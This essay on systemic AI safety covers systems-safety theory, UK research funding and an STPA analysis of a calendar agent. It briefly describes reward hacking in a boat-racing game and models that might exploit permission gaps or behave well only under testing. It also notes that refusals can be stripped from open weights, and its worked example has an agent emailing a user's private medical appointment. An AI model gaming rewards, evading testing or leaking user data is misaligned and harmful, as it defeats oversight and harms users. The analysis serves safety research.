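# Systemic AI safety: assessing and protecting the systems in which advanced AI is used

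## What systemic AI safety means and why a safe model may not be enough

Systemic AI safety is the study of the risks that arise when people use advanced AI within a larger system, such as a hospital, a bank or a government department, and of ways to protect that system. Much AI safety research focuses more narrowly on the AI model. Researchers train it to refuse dangerous requests, or test what it can do before a company releases it. Systemic AI safety starts from the observation that a model can behave well and still contribute to a serious failure.

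The word "AI" can refer to three things that the field has to distinguish. A *model* is the trained AI itself, in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and interface through which it acts. A *deployment* is an AI system in use in a particular setting, with its users, its operators and their rules. For example, two hospitals might buy the same program for drafting discharge letters. A doctor at the first hospital reads and signs every letter, but the second sends the letters out unread. Both use the same model and AI system, but a wrong dose that the doctor would take a minute to correct at the first hospital may kill a patient at the second.

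An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The European Commission also treats agents as AI systems in its explanation of how EU law applies to them, and says they typically contain a general-purpose model.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) defined systemic AI safety in 2024, when it opened a grants programme on the subject. It said the field aims to understand and reduce the wider risks to society from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". It gave cyberattacks as an example. A test of dangerous capabilities measures how much a model could help an attacker, while systemic work measures how vulnerable the power grid or the hospital network is to such an attack and looks for ways to reduce that vulnerability.

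A companion document for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, uses AI-generated misinformation to show how systemic safety differs from model-level safety. Research into training methods that make a model's output more factual is model-level safety, which the programme would not fund. The programme would consider research into how to build people's trust in authentic content while AI output stays unreliable. Both projects address the same harm, but only the first tries to change the model.

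### Safety as a property of the whole

The reasoning behind this comes from engineering. Nancy Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and leaves it to the people with a stake in the system to decide which losses count. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions turn unfavourable. For Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, safety is an *emergent* property: it arises from the way the parts interact, and nobody can find it by inspecting the parts singly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies this tradition to AI, characterises emergence in a handy way. An emergent property has a short description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. (A traffic jam is easy to describe on a map of the road and hopeless to describe car by car.)

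NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost during its descent in December 1999, shows how a system can fail even when each part works as specified. Each landing leg had a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground, and the flight software used that signal to shut down the descent engines. In the most likely account of the loss, the legs jolted the sensors into a brief false signal as they unfolded high above the surface, and the software stored the signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Such behaviour was normal for these sensors, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signals. Each part would therefore have passed a test against its own specification.

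Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often confuse them. Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun that is equally reliable wherever it is fired. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not. Leveson argues that sound components therefore don't guarantee a safe system, and that systems theory should add to the study of components rather than replace it.

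Roel Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, carried these ideas over to AI. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, took seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and worked out what each asks of the people who build or govern AI. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Accidents involve the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, so a chain of events that ends in one "root cause" explains too little. A low probability of failure is a poor substitute for explicit limits on what the system may do. Operator error reflects the conditions in which the operator works. Software can do precisely what its specification asks and still be dangerous, since most of the trouble lies in the specification. Systems drift towards higher risk, particularly under pressure to cut costs. And blame gets in the way of learning. (Leveson also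 built a procedure for finding hazards on this basis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA.)

Predictive policing is one of Dobbe's examples. Engineers can adjust a model that forecasts crime until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police who use it already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and engineers will then train the next version of the model on those arrest records. A fairness score for the model cannot measure this feedback loop, because the loop also depends on where the police patrol and whom they arrest.

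Dobbe also discusses a March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

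Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, relying partly on a risk-classification system. Dobbe analyses this as a failure of control. A person or system controlling a process needs a goal with limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a workable understanding of the process. The Dutch system could act on households, but it used illegitimate data, had no safeguard against false accusations, and did not account for how they would affect families.

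All of these analyses were made after the accidents. They show that analyzing the model alone would have missed important causes, but they don't show that a systems analysis would have prevented the harm. Dobbe concedes that the method will not transfer easily to AI, because AI is so flexible and fails in so many ways that the process is difficult to describe well. Sometimes the main benefit of the method may be to reveal that using AI was a bad idea.

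Three years later, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the argument to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that defined safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition describes reliability rather than safety. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but malicious users can use it to persecute people. An unreliable model can also be used safely. Weather models often get the forecast wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation" and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, at least in some respects, so safety-critical work should often go to simpler models. The first claim follows from Dobbe's definition of safety. The second also assumes that general-purpose models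 are too complex and opaque for anyone to build adequate protection around them. That may be true in some settings, but the weather example shows that it can't be assumed in all of them.

### Other meanings of "systemic"

Readers who search for the term will run into at least two neighbours with nearly the same name.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists "systemic safety" as one of four research problems in machine learning (ML), alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. It uses the term to mean using ML to fix problems in the surroundings in which AI operates. One example is cyber defence, where models could detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually patch them. This protects AI too, because an attacker who takes over ordinary software can also take over the AI running on it. The other example is better decision-making, where models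 could forecast events or raise considerations that leaders have overlooked. The paper draws a parallel with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were dependable technology but misunderstanding and political turbulence made them unsafe.

This overlaps with the British programme, which also welcomes AI-powered defences, but the UK definition is broader. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed technical researchers and asked what machine learning could do about the context. The UK definition also covers work that uses no machine learning, such as a training course for judges on AI-generated evidence or an insurance scheme.

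European law uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, security, rights or society at large, and must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

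Systemic safety researchers would recognise the harms listed in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. However, the legal classification depends on the model. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it passes a threshold. If every hospital in a region used a model that only reads X-rays, and that model started to miss the same tumours everywhere at once, this would be a clear problem for systemic AI safety. It would not be a systemic risk under the Act, because the model is not a general-purpose one, though other parts of the law might well apply to it.

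According to Dobbe, the International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" in a fourth sense, to mean any risks from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, including lost jobs, market concentration, environmental damage and copyright infringement.

### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), makes the best-known case for looking beyond the model. The essay is mostly about misuse, and its argument depends on who has the information needed to recognize it, rather than on emergence in Leveson's sense.

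Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on who receives it, what it links to and what the user does next. The model has only the information the user supplies, so a malicious user can ask for help with the harmless part of a job and withhold the rest. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful content is on the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer could be certain that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

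Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same holds for biological weapons, because most of what a would-be terrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general. They say it also holds for disinformation, because a propagandist can have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading frame by hand. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so a model that never wrote a falsehood would still be useful to a propagandist. None of these uses requires a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model break its own rules.

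A model that judges requests one by one will therefore err in both directions, helping some attackers and turning away honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attacks reach their targets. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They also favour monitoring by the companies that host models, since an analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a model that sees only one query. They argue that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do rather than try to certify that nobody can misuse the model, since somebody always can. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little to gain from building the strongest possible attack with its own product.

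The essay allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay at first also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person consented. A footnote now accepts this objection and adds that a model can avoid such images only by refusing to make any nudes. It says that many developers accept this trade and that it is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. This footnote may be the most useful part of the essay, because it weighs the harm a blanket refusal prevents against the legitimate use it blocks, rather than asking what safety is a property of.

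Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agreeing with some of the essay and disputing the rest. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the AI system or the context of deployment. In O'Keefe's view, finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either approach do not help.

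The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask where one can determine whether something is safe, while O'Keefe asks where one can usefully act. Both can be right, just as good brakes do not make a road safe but a car maker should still fit them. The remaining dispute is over how often the model is the best place to act, and two cases quite different from phishing test the answer.

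#### Dangerous knowledge in a downloadable model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and alter it. The developer can't recall these copies, and because they may run on private computers, it loses the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor count as an advantage of closed models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. It leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and according to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on the risks of open-weight models, anyone with the weights can remove the refusals without much difficulty.

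The developer's best chance to act is therefore on the model itself, before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less to uncover. Researchers at UK AISI rate curating the training data and auditing the model with full access, to inform the release decision, as the two most important techniques for such models. They present this as a best guess that later research may change. This case seems to support O'Keefe's view.

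But filtering text about pathogens out of a model's training data also removes biology that could help vaccine researchers, and a user can still paste a missing paper into the conversation. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines says that how well dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence is still a research question. The company therefore combines safety testing of the model with work on what it calls the ecosystem, through staged releases and support for defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also recommends investment in public and institutional readiness alongside any release.

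One premise of the 2024 essay also holds up less well now. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models added little to the biological threat, since the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. During 2025, several leading developers reported that their models were approaching the thresholds they had set for critical risk. If a model can guide someone through the laboratory steps, the argument about missing context still stands, but the loss from refusing a whole narrow topic starts to look small compared with the harm it prevents.

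#### A model with unwanted goals

The argument from missing context assumes that a person hides the context from an otherwise safe model. If the model itself pursues goals that its developers did not want, there may be no such person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent trained to play a boat-racing game that was rewarded for points, a poor stand-in for winning. It got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats, without ever finishing the race. More information about the user's intentions would not have helped, because the fault came from training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore write that a misaligned system "may be unsafe in and of itself". Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They list reward hacking, the technical name for such behaviour, among the failures that differ from misuse, and they expect their argument to apply less strongly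 to such failures.

The burning boat did no harm because it was in a game. How much damage a model with bad aims can do depends on what it has permission to touch, whether anyone checks its actions, and how quickly they can stop it. These are all features of the AI system and its deployment. Controlling such a model from outside is harder than filtering spam, because the controls would have to work against the model they surround rather than against attackers elsewhere. The model might find gaps in its permissions or behave well only while someone is testing it. Whoever sets the permissions needs evidence about the model to decide how tight they should be, and has to leave a margin for whatever the tests missed.

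## What the research programmes set out to study

The British government first funded tests of AI models. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, released its first public test results in May 2024. The same week, at the AI Seoul Summit, technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for research on protecting the society in which AI models are used. *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* quotes her as saying that model testing was now in place, and that the next phase had to be about making AI safe "across the whole of society".

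The AI Safety Institute planned the grants in two stages and opened the first that autumn. A British team could ask for up to £200,000 for an exploratory project, and pass up to 30% of the money to partners abroad. The institute told applicants in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) that the scope was "deliberately broad". It would judge the first stage mainly by whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in the second, and whether researchers came to share an understanding of what systemic AI safety is.

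### Five problems and a short horizon

The call asked applicants to look two to five years ahead, and the institute was less interested in capabilities that might take much longer. It expected more of the economy to adopt AI, and models to act on users' behalf, deal with one another, produce better audio and video, and perhaps adapt to each user's tastes and beliefs. The prediction that models would act for users came true early. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), dates a sharp increase in the deployment of agents to 2025.

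In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the institute listed five problems that cut across sectors. One was how to monitor which parts of society advanced AI is most likely to affect, and how to get that information from the people who notice a risk to those who can act on it. The institute suggested borrowing simulations and stress tests from climate science, epidemiology and finance.

Another aim was to design markets that put a price on AI risk. If insurers could tell a careful deployment from a careless one, a hospital that sent out AI-drafted letters unread would pay more for its cover than one where doctors checked them. The institute wanted better pricing for harms that already fall on particular communities and for rare catastrophes. Catastrophes are presumably much harder to price, since insurers have few past claims to work from.

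Some of the problems agents cause may appear only after release, when they interact with other agents or act on the outside world. The call sought research on which of these problems developers cannot address beforehand, and on what shared infrastructure, such as activity logs and ways to identify agents, would help. It also sought technical and institutional tools for governance. Suggestions included a version of the circuit breaker, which halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far too fast, and technology that would let the authorities monitor AI in real time without exposing private data.

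The fifth problem the institute identified was that people can rely on AI too much or too little. Relying on it too much includes acting on wrong outputs and having no plan for when the system is unavailable. How much reliance is acceptable depends on how critical the task is and how easily someone could replace the model.

The institute illustrated this last problem with medical and legal chatbots. Researchers already had benchmarks, such as MedQA and LegalBench, that measure how well models answer medical and legal questions, but they had no standard way to measure how many people were asking such questions or what they did with the answers. A regulator could therefore know that a model would pass a medical exam without knowing how many patients had changed their medication on its advice. Attempts to imagine the consequences of wider use had also remained qualitative, without numerical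 models like those used in climate science.

Besides these five problems, the call outlined projects in ten sectors, including schools, courts, farming and the emergency services, and invited applicants to propose problems of their own.

### What the grants produced

More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and the AI Security Institute chose 20 to fund. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, each award was worth up to £200,000. The 20 awards therefore total at most £4 million, less than half of the sum announced in Seoul.

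The winning projects were spread unevenly over the five problems. Six of the 20 titles mention agents, and none mentions insurance or the pricing of risk. Some projects also fit poorly with the institute's rule that work on the model itself was out of scope. One Oxford project, AI and Hard Choices, is building decision-support AI that can recognise a hard choice and help people to structure it around their own priorities, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. This may well be useful, but it is largely an attempt to build a better AI system. Another Oxford team is working on ways to test, and eventually certify, agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, for example to send emails or make bank transfers.

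The clearest published result comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its security research centre, CETaS, used its grant to study how AI-generated falsehoods contribute to disorder after terrorist attacks, riots and military confrontations. Stockwell (2026) explains in *Riot Starter* that just after an attack, people want to know what happened but little reliable information exists. Hostile actors can fill that gap with convincing fakes, made quickly and in bulk, while a growing number of people turn to chatbots for their news.

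The centre's February 2026 report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which such threats played a significant part, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The threats included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, and attempts to corrupt the data from which AI models learn. One of the crises was the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, which Stockwell (2025) mentioned in *Meta Oversight Board* when describing the project to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

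A count like this shows that the problem is common, but not how many of these crises would have gone better without AI. That is much harder to measure, because rumours spread after attacks long before machines could generate them. Poland Insight reports that in elections, the effect so far has mostly been to confuse voters rather than to change results.

The recommendations are systemic in the institute's sense because they concern how a country responds rather than how a model behaves. The researchers want the British government to adopt an AI-specific crisis strategy, with clear protocols for officials when someone uses AI to distort public understanding of a fast-moving event. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they found existing crisis frameworks could not cope with the speed and scale of the problem. The Independent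 reported in *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* that they also want the media regulator to look into AI's part in false news after major incidents.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, won a grant for SAFEHAZ, a project on AI in high-hazard industries, where a mistake can cause a major accident. HSE says it has examined how AI affects process safety at such sites with the institute's support. This is almost certainly the same project, but HSE does not seem to have published the findings. In 2026/27 it plans to study how people's own performance changes when they hand part of their thinking to a machine ("cognitive offloading") in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. CLIO, a project by the company Newton's Tree on overseeing language models in clinical use, does not appear to have published results either.

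More than two years after Seoul, there is still little public evidence from the programme. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the institute expected the projects to deliver over about 12 months from their announcement in 2025, and academic papers often take longer than that to appear.

### Four priorities, and perhaps fewer

The institute meanwhile set up a team of its own, called Societal Resilience, to monitor how people use frontier AI and to advise the government on the risks. It chose a much shorter list of subjects. The AI Security Institute, in *Navigating the uncharted*, named four:

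- critical overreliance, where operators of power grids, supply chains or telephone networks come to depend on AI for decisions that could cause an accident or a widespread failure
- emotional dependence, especially among young or vulnerable people who use AI companions
- fraud and other crime, which AI makes more convincing and easier to commit on a large scale
- financial instability, if AI agents trading in the same markets make a crash or a shortage of cash more likely

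The team picked risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could do serious harm, and that the team thought it could track and reduce. It planned to map where people use AI, including uses their employers have not approved, then find out who is most vulnerable and test which remedies work.

Emotional dependence on chatbots shows why the ability to track a risk might matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research on r/ChatGPT, an online forum for users of the chatbot, which found that talk of attachment and dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. A team monitoring the forum could have noticed the rise that much earlier.

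Outside researchers get funding for these four subjects through the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened in March 2025. Government Technology put the total at £5 million in *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Projects can receive between £50,000 and £200,000, and academics and non-profits in any country may apply. But the fund covers four broad challenges in AI security, so systemic disruption competes for money with subjects such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards. The institute has also funded a Trinity College Dublin study of companion app design, described in *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*.

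The AI Security Institute does not appear to have opened the second stage of the systemic grants. In *Grants*, it lists the programme as closed, with the first 20 projects under way, and mentions no successor.

The team has probably changed its name since. In December 2025 the institute was advertising jobs in Societal Resilience. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertised a job in a team called Societal Impacts, with a very similar description. It lists the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and "malicious social engineering" (manipulating people into giving something away), but does not include critical overreliance or financial instability.

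A job advert is weak evidence about a research agenda, and this one is not presented as complete. In May 2026 UK AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers research on societal resilience. Still, the two subjects missing from the advert are the ones in which a failure spreads from one institution to the next. They are also the hardest to study with the methods it lists, which are mainly experiments on people using AI, tests of models and the collection of public data.

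The sums look small beside the institute's spending on alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million, some of it from partners outside the government, and offered up to £1 million per project, five times the maximum for a systemic project. The comparison is rough because the Challenge Fund pays for both kinds of work and alignment experiments can need expensive computing. But the first systemic grants cannot have cost much more than a quarter of the alignment fund's initial £15 million.

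### A fourth pillar in Singapore

Outside Britain, the subject gained recognition in 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their 2025 agenda had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth, arguing that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new part covers monitoring of AI across society, incident response, and the infrastructure and institutions that agents need.

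Open-weight models were part of the reason. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a closed model can help with a cyberattack today, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability within about a year, so hospitals and power companies would have roughly that long to prepare.

Bengio and colleagues also write in the agenda that tests of what models can do are "almost ubiquitous", though of very uneven quality, whereas audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them "are not common". They give no figures, so this is best read as the shared impression of people who work in the field. It is consistent with their report that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. When a company has the means to prevent a failure and does not use them, another test of the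 model will not explain why. Someone has to find out who in the company knew about the problem, who could have delayed the release, and what they stood to lose by doing so.

The Singapore agenda is still narrower than the British call. It leaves out policy research and concentrates on general-purpose AI, so a regional hospital's AI tool for reading X-rays or a training course for judges would not clearly fit. It also has no budget.

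### Whether the agenda is too broad

An agenda that covers trading agents, wearable cameras and trade union training gives a funder little help in choosing between two good proposals. It also makes the results hard to combine, and if the projects share neither a method nor a measure, their findings may remain separate. For example, nobody can use a count of crises involving deepfakes to decide how closely to supervise AI in a chemical plant.

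The institute said it did not yet know where the main problems lay. It wanted to hear from researchers it had overlooked, and £200,000 is a fairly cheap way to find out whether an idea has merit. A broad call seems right to me for a first round, because a narrow one in 2024 could easily have missed the rapid spread of agents.

But that defence depends on the second stage. Exploratory grants are worth their cost if someone compares the results and puts more money into the best of them, and the institute itself made this the main test of the first round. Its team did narrow the agenda, but it cited severity and feasibility as its reasons and did not mention the grants' findings.

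*Systemic* work can also become too narrow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that the institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad safety towards national security, and that changing "safety" to "security" in its name put the concerns of civil society out of scope. The grants are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since the institute announced them under its new name and they include AI risk training for union workers and studies of privacy. The June 2026 advert fits the criticism better because it emphasises crime and manipulation.

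A second round could be narrower and still cover several sectors if it studied the same question in each. Researchers could use the institute's own example and ask how many people act on AI advice in medicine and in law, how often that advice is wrong, and what those people would do if the system went down for a day. They could then compare a hospital with a court, and the answers would help whoever had to decide which to protect first.

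## Finding hazards in one deployment, step by step

People who have chosen a hospital to protect must then decide how much of it to study. The AI that drafts its discharge letters depends on the patient records, the doctors who sign the letters, the managers who set the doctors' workload and the company that updates the model. Any of these could contribute to a patient getting the wrong dose, but nobody has time to analyse them all.

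The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) leaves the choice of system boundary to the analyst, but advises including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. In its example of a nuclear power station, whether a leak kills anyone may depend on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. The engineers cannot change either, but they have some control over the leak. STPA therefore separates hazards, such as the leak, from losses, such as the deaths. Analysts concentrate on hazards because those lie inside the boundary.

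Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguish three layers at which one can evaluate AI:

- capability, meaning what the AI system and its technical parts do when tested on their own
- human interaction, meaning what happens when particular people use it for particular purposes
- systemic impact, meaning the effects on the institutions, economy or natural environment around it

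Misinformation is the main example. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, but whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is reading and whether the app labels its output as synthetic. Any resulting damage to public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking organisations.

If the boundary is too narrow, the analysis misses whatever turns an error into harm. A letter-drafting program would get the same capability test score at two hospitals, even if a doctor reads the letters at only one of them. Watching doctors use the program would reveal that difference, but could still miss effects that are tiny for each user and large in total. If the program made every doctor slightly more likely to prescribe the same antibiotic, a study of one ward would probably not detect the change, though bacteria across the region might become resistant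 to the drug.

A very wide boundary makes it hard to tell what the AI changed, because many other things in a society vary too. The analyst will also find hazards that nobody on the project can remove, such as a national shortage of nurses, and will have less time to check how the program copies doses into letters.

In practice, people have mostly scoped assessments too narrowly. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of. Most tested capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Bengio and colleagues had a similar impression in 2026.

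*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found that drawing the boundary around the model alone also creates a problem for STPA in particular. STPA examines who controls what. Developers control the model's training data and design, but they do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what the model learns.

### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA

Engineers still commonly use two methods of finding hazards that are much older than STPA. In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as a patient receiving ten times the right dose, and repeatedly asks how it could happen. The answers form a tree, with causes joined by "and" if they must occur together (the letter is wrong *and* the doctor misses it) or by "or" if any one of them is enough. If the analyst knows how often each failure occurs, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the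 unwanted event. But the analysis only covers unwanted events that the analyst has already thought of.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what the effect would be and whether anyone would notice. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". A failure that scores 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, so it would come before one that scores 9, 2 and 2, which gets 36. The method needs a fairly detailed design, as NASA notes in its guidance on software, so only a preliminary version is possible early in a project. Because the analyst considers one cause at a time, FMEA can also miss two minor faults that are dangerous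 together.

Leveson and Thomas object that both methods assume that accidents come from failures and that the parts of a system behave the same alone as they do together. They describe a day when rental cars brought the ferries of Washington state to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. Every device worked as designed, but the cars could not leave the ferries until tow trucks came for them.

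STPA starts from the losses that people want to prevent and a diagram of who or what directs each process. A *controller* (a person, an organisation or software) gives instructions to a process and gets feedback from it. It chooses its instructions using a *process model*, its beliefs about the state of that process. The analyst looks for instructions that would create a hazard, then for reasons a controller might give them. Since the diagram shows functions rather than physical parts, the analysis can begin before there is a detailed design.

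According to Leveson and Thomas, every comparison of the methods has found that STPA identifies all the causes that the older methods do and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, however, and independent results are less one-sided. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and compared the outcome with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two gave similar results. (Their detection scale seems to run backwards, with the highest score for causes that existing checks would almost certainly catch. That would distort the ranking of the failures but not the list of them.)

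FMEA is well suited to an automatic brake with a settled design, so the similarity may not hold for systems whose parts interact less predictably. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) tried both methods on a text-to-image product at three stages: preparing the data, connecting the model to other models, and use. The methods helped them find functional problems and also social and ethical ones, which neither method was designed to find.

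### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues in an email that reveals the appointment.

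Nobody attacked the agent, and no tool broke. An FMEA that checked each tool separately could have missed the problem. A fault tree would have revealed it only if someone had thought to make "email reveals private information" its top event.

The published analysis goes quickly from losses to requirements and includes no control structure or table of unsafe control actions. In the fuller version below, an asterisk marks anything not in the paper.

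#### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the stakeholders, asks what each values, and restates each value as a loss. Doshi and colleagues name the user, who values privacy, and the other people attending the events, who value timely news of changes. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent might move or delete something important, but they don't list this as a loss.

- L1: Someone learns private information that the user did not want to share.
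- L2: People hear too late that an event has changed.
- L3*: An important event does not take place.

A hazard should describe a state of the whole system and not name a faulty part, since that would narrow the search for causes too early. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is meant to define what unsafe means.

- H1: People have access to private details of events they are not attending. [L1]
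- H2*: People have the wrong time for an event they are due to attend. [L2, L3]
- H3*: An event that the user needs is missing from the calendar, or is at a time the user cannot make. [L3]

If Bob deletes the email unread, the hazard has occurred but caused no loss. The analyst assumes the worst case, in which Bob reads it and forwards it to the team.

#### Who controls what*

The employer is at the top of the control structure and decides which tools the agent may use and what instructions it gets. The user is next, and directs the agent by editing the calendar and answering the agent's questions. The agent controls the calendar and the outgoing email. Feedback travels upwards when the calendar returns a list of events to the agent and when the agent asks the user to approve a new time. Bob is at the edge of the system and only receives messages.

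A weakness is already visible, because the agent can send emails but has no reliable information about what is private. The user has that information but has approved only a time, not the wording of an email. The agent is therefore a controller that can act but lacks the feedback to choose a safe action, which Leveson and Thomas list among the flaws that a diagram can make obvious.

#### Unsafe control actions

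The analyst then considers how each action could create a hazard by not happening, by happening, by happening at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping too soon or going on too long. Listing events changes nothing outside the agent, so the table covers only the other two tools.

| | Changing an event | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The agent leaves a clash in place, so the user misses one of the events* [H3] | The agent moves a meeting without telling the people attending it [H2] |
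| Done when it creates a hazard | The agent moves or deletes an event that the user cannot miss [H3] | The agent tells Bob about the user's medical appointment [H1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves a meeting after people have set off for it* [H2] | The agent announces a new time before changing the calendar, and the change then fails* [H2] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps moving meetings after resolving the clash, until one is at a time the user cannot make* [H3] | The agent emails some of the people attending and then stops* [H2] |

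Five of the eight entries are new, and none is very unusual. The table mainly helps by making the analyst consider the dull cases as well as the embarrassing one.

#### Loss scenarios and requirements

The next step is to ask why an unsafe control action might happen. The agent might tell Bob about the appointment for several reasons:

- The calendar does not mark the appointment as private, and the model fails to infer this from the title.
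- The employer has told the agent to give a reason for every change, so it gives the true one.*
- The user would have objected to the email but never saw it.*
- The agent writes a harmless email, but the calendar program automatically adds details of the clashing event.*

A better model would help with the first of these and perhaps the second. It would do nothing about the calendar program.

This step is the hardest to do consistently because it has no equivalent of the four-part table to work through. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, intended in part to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check a set of scenarios for gaps.

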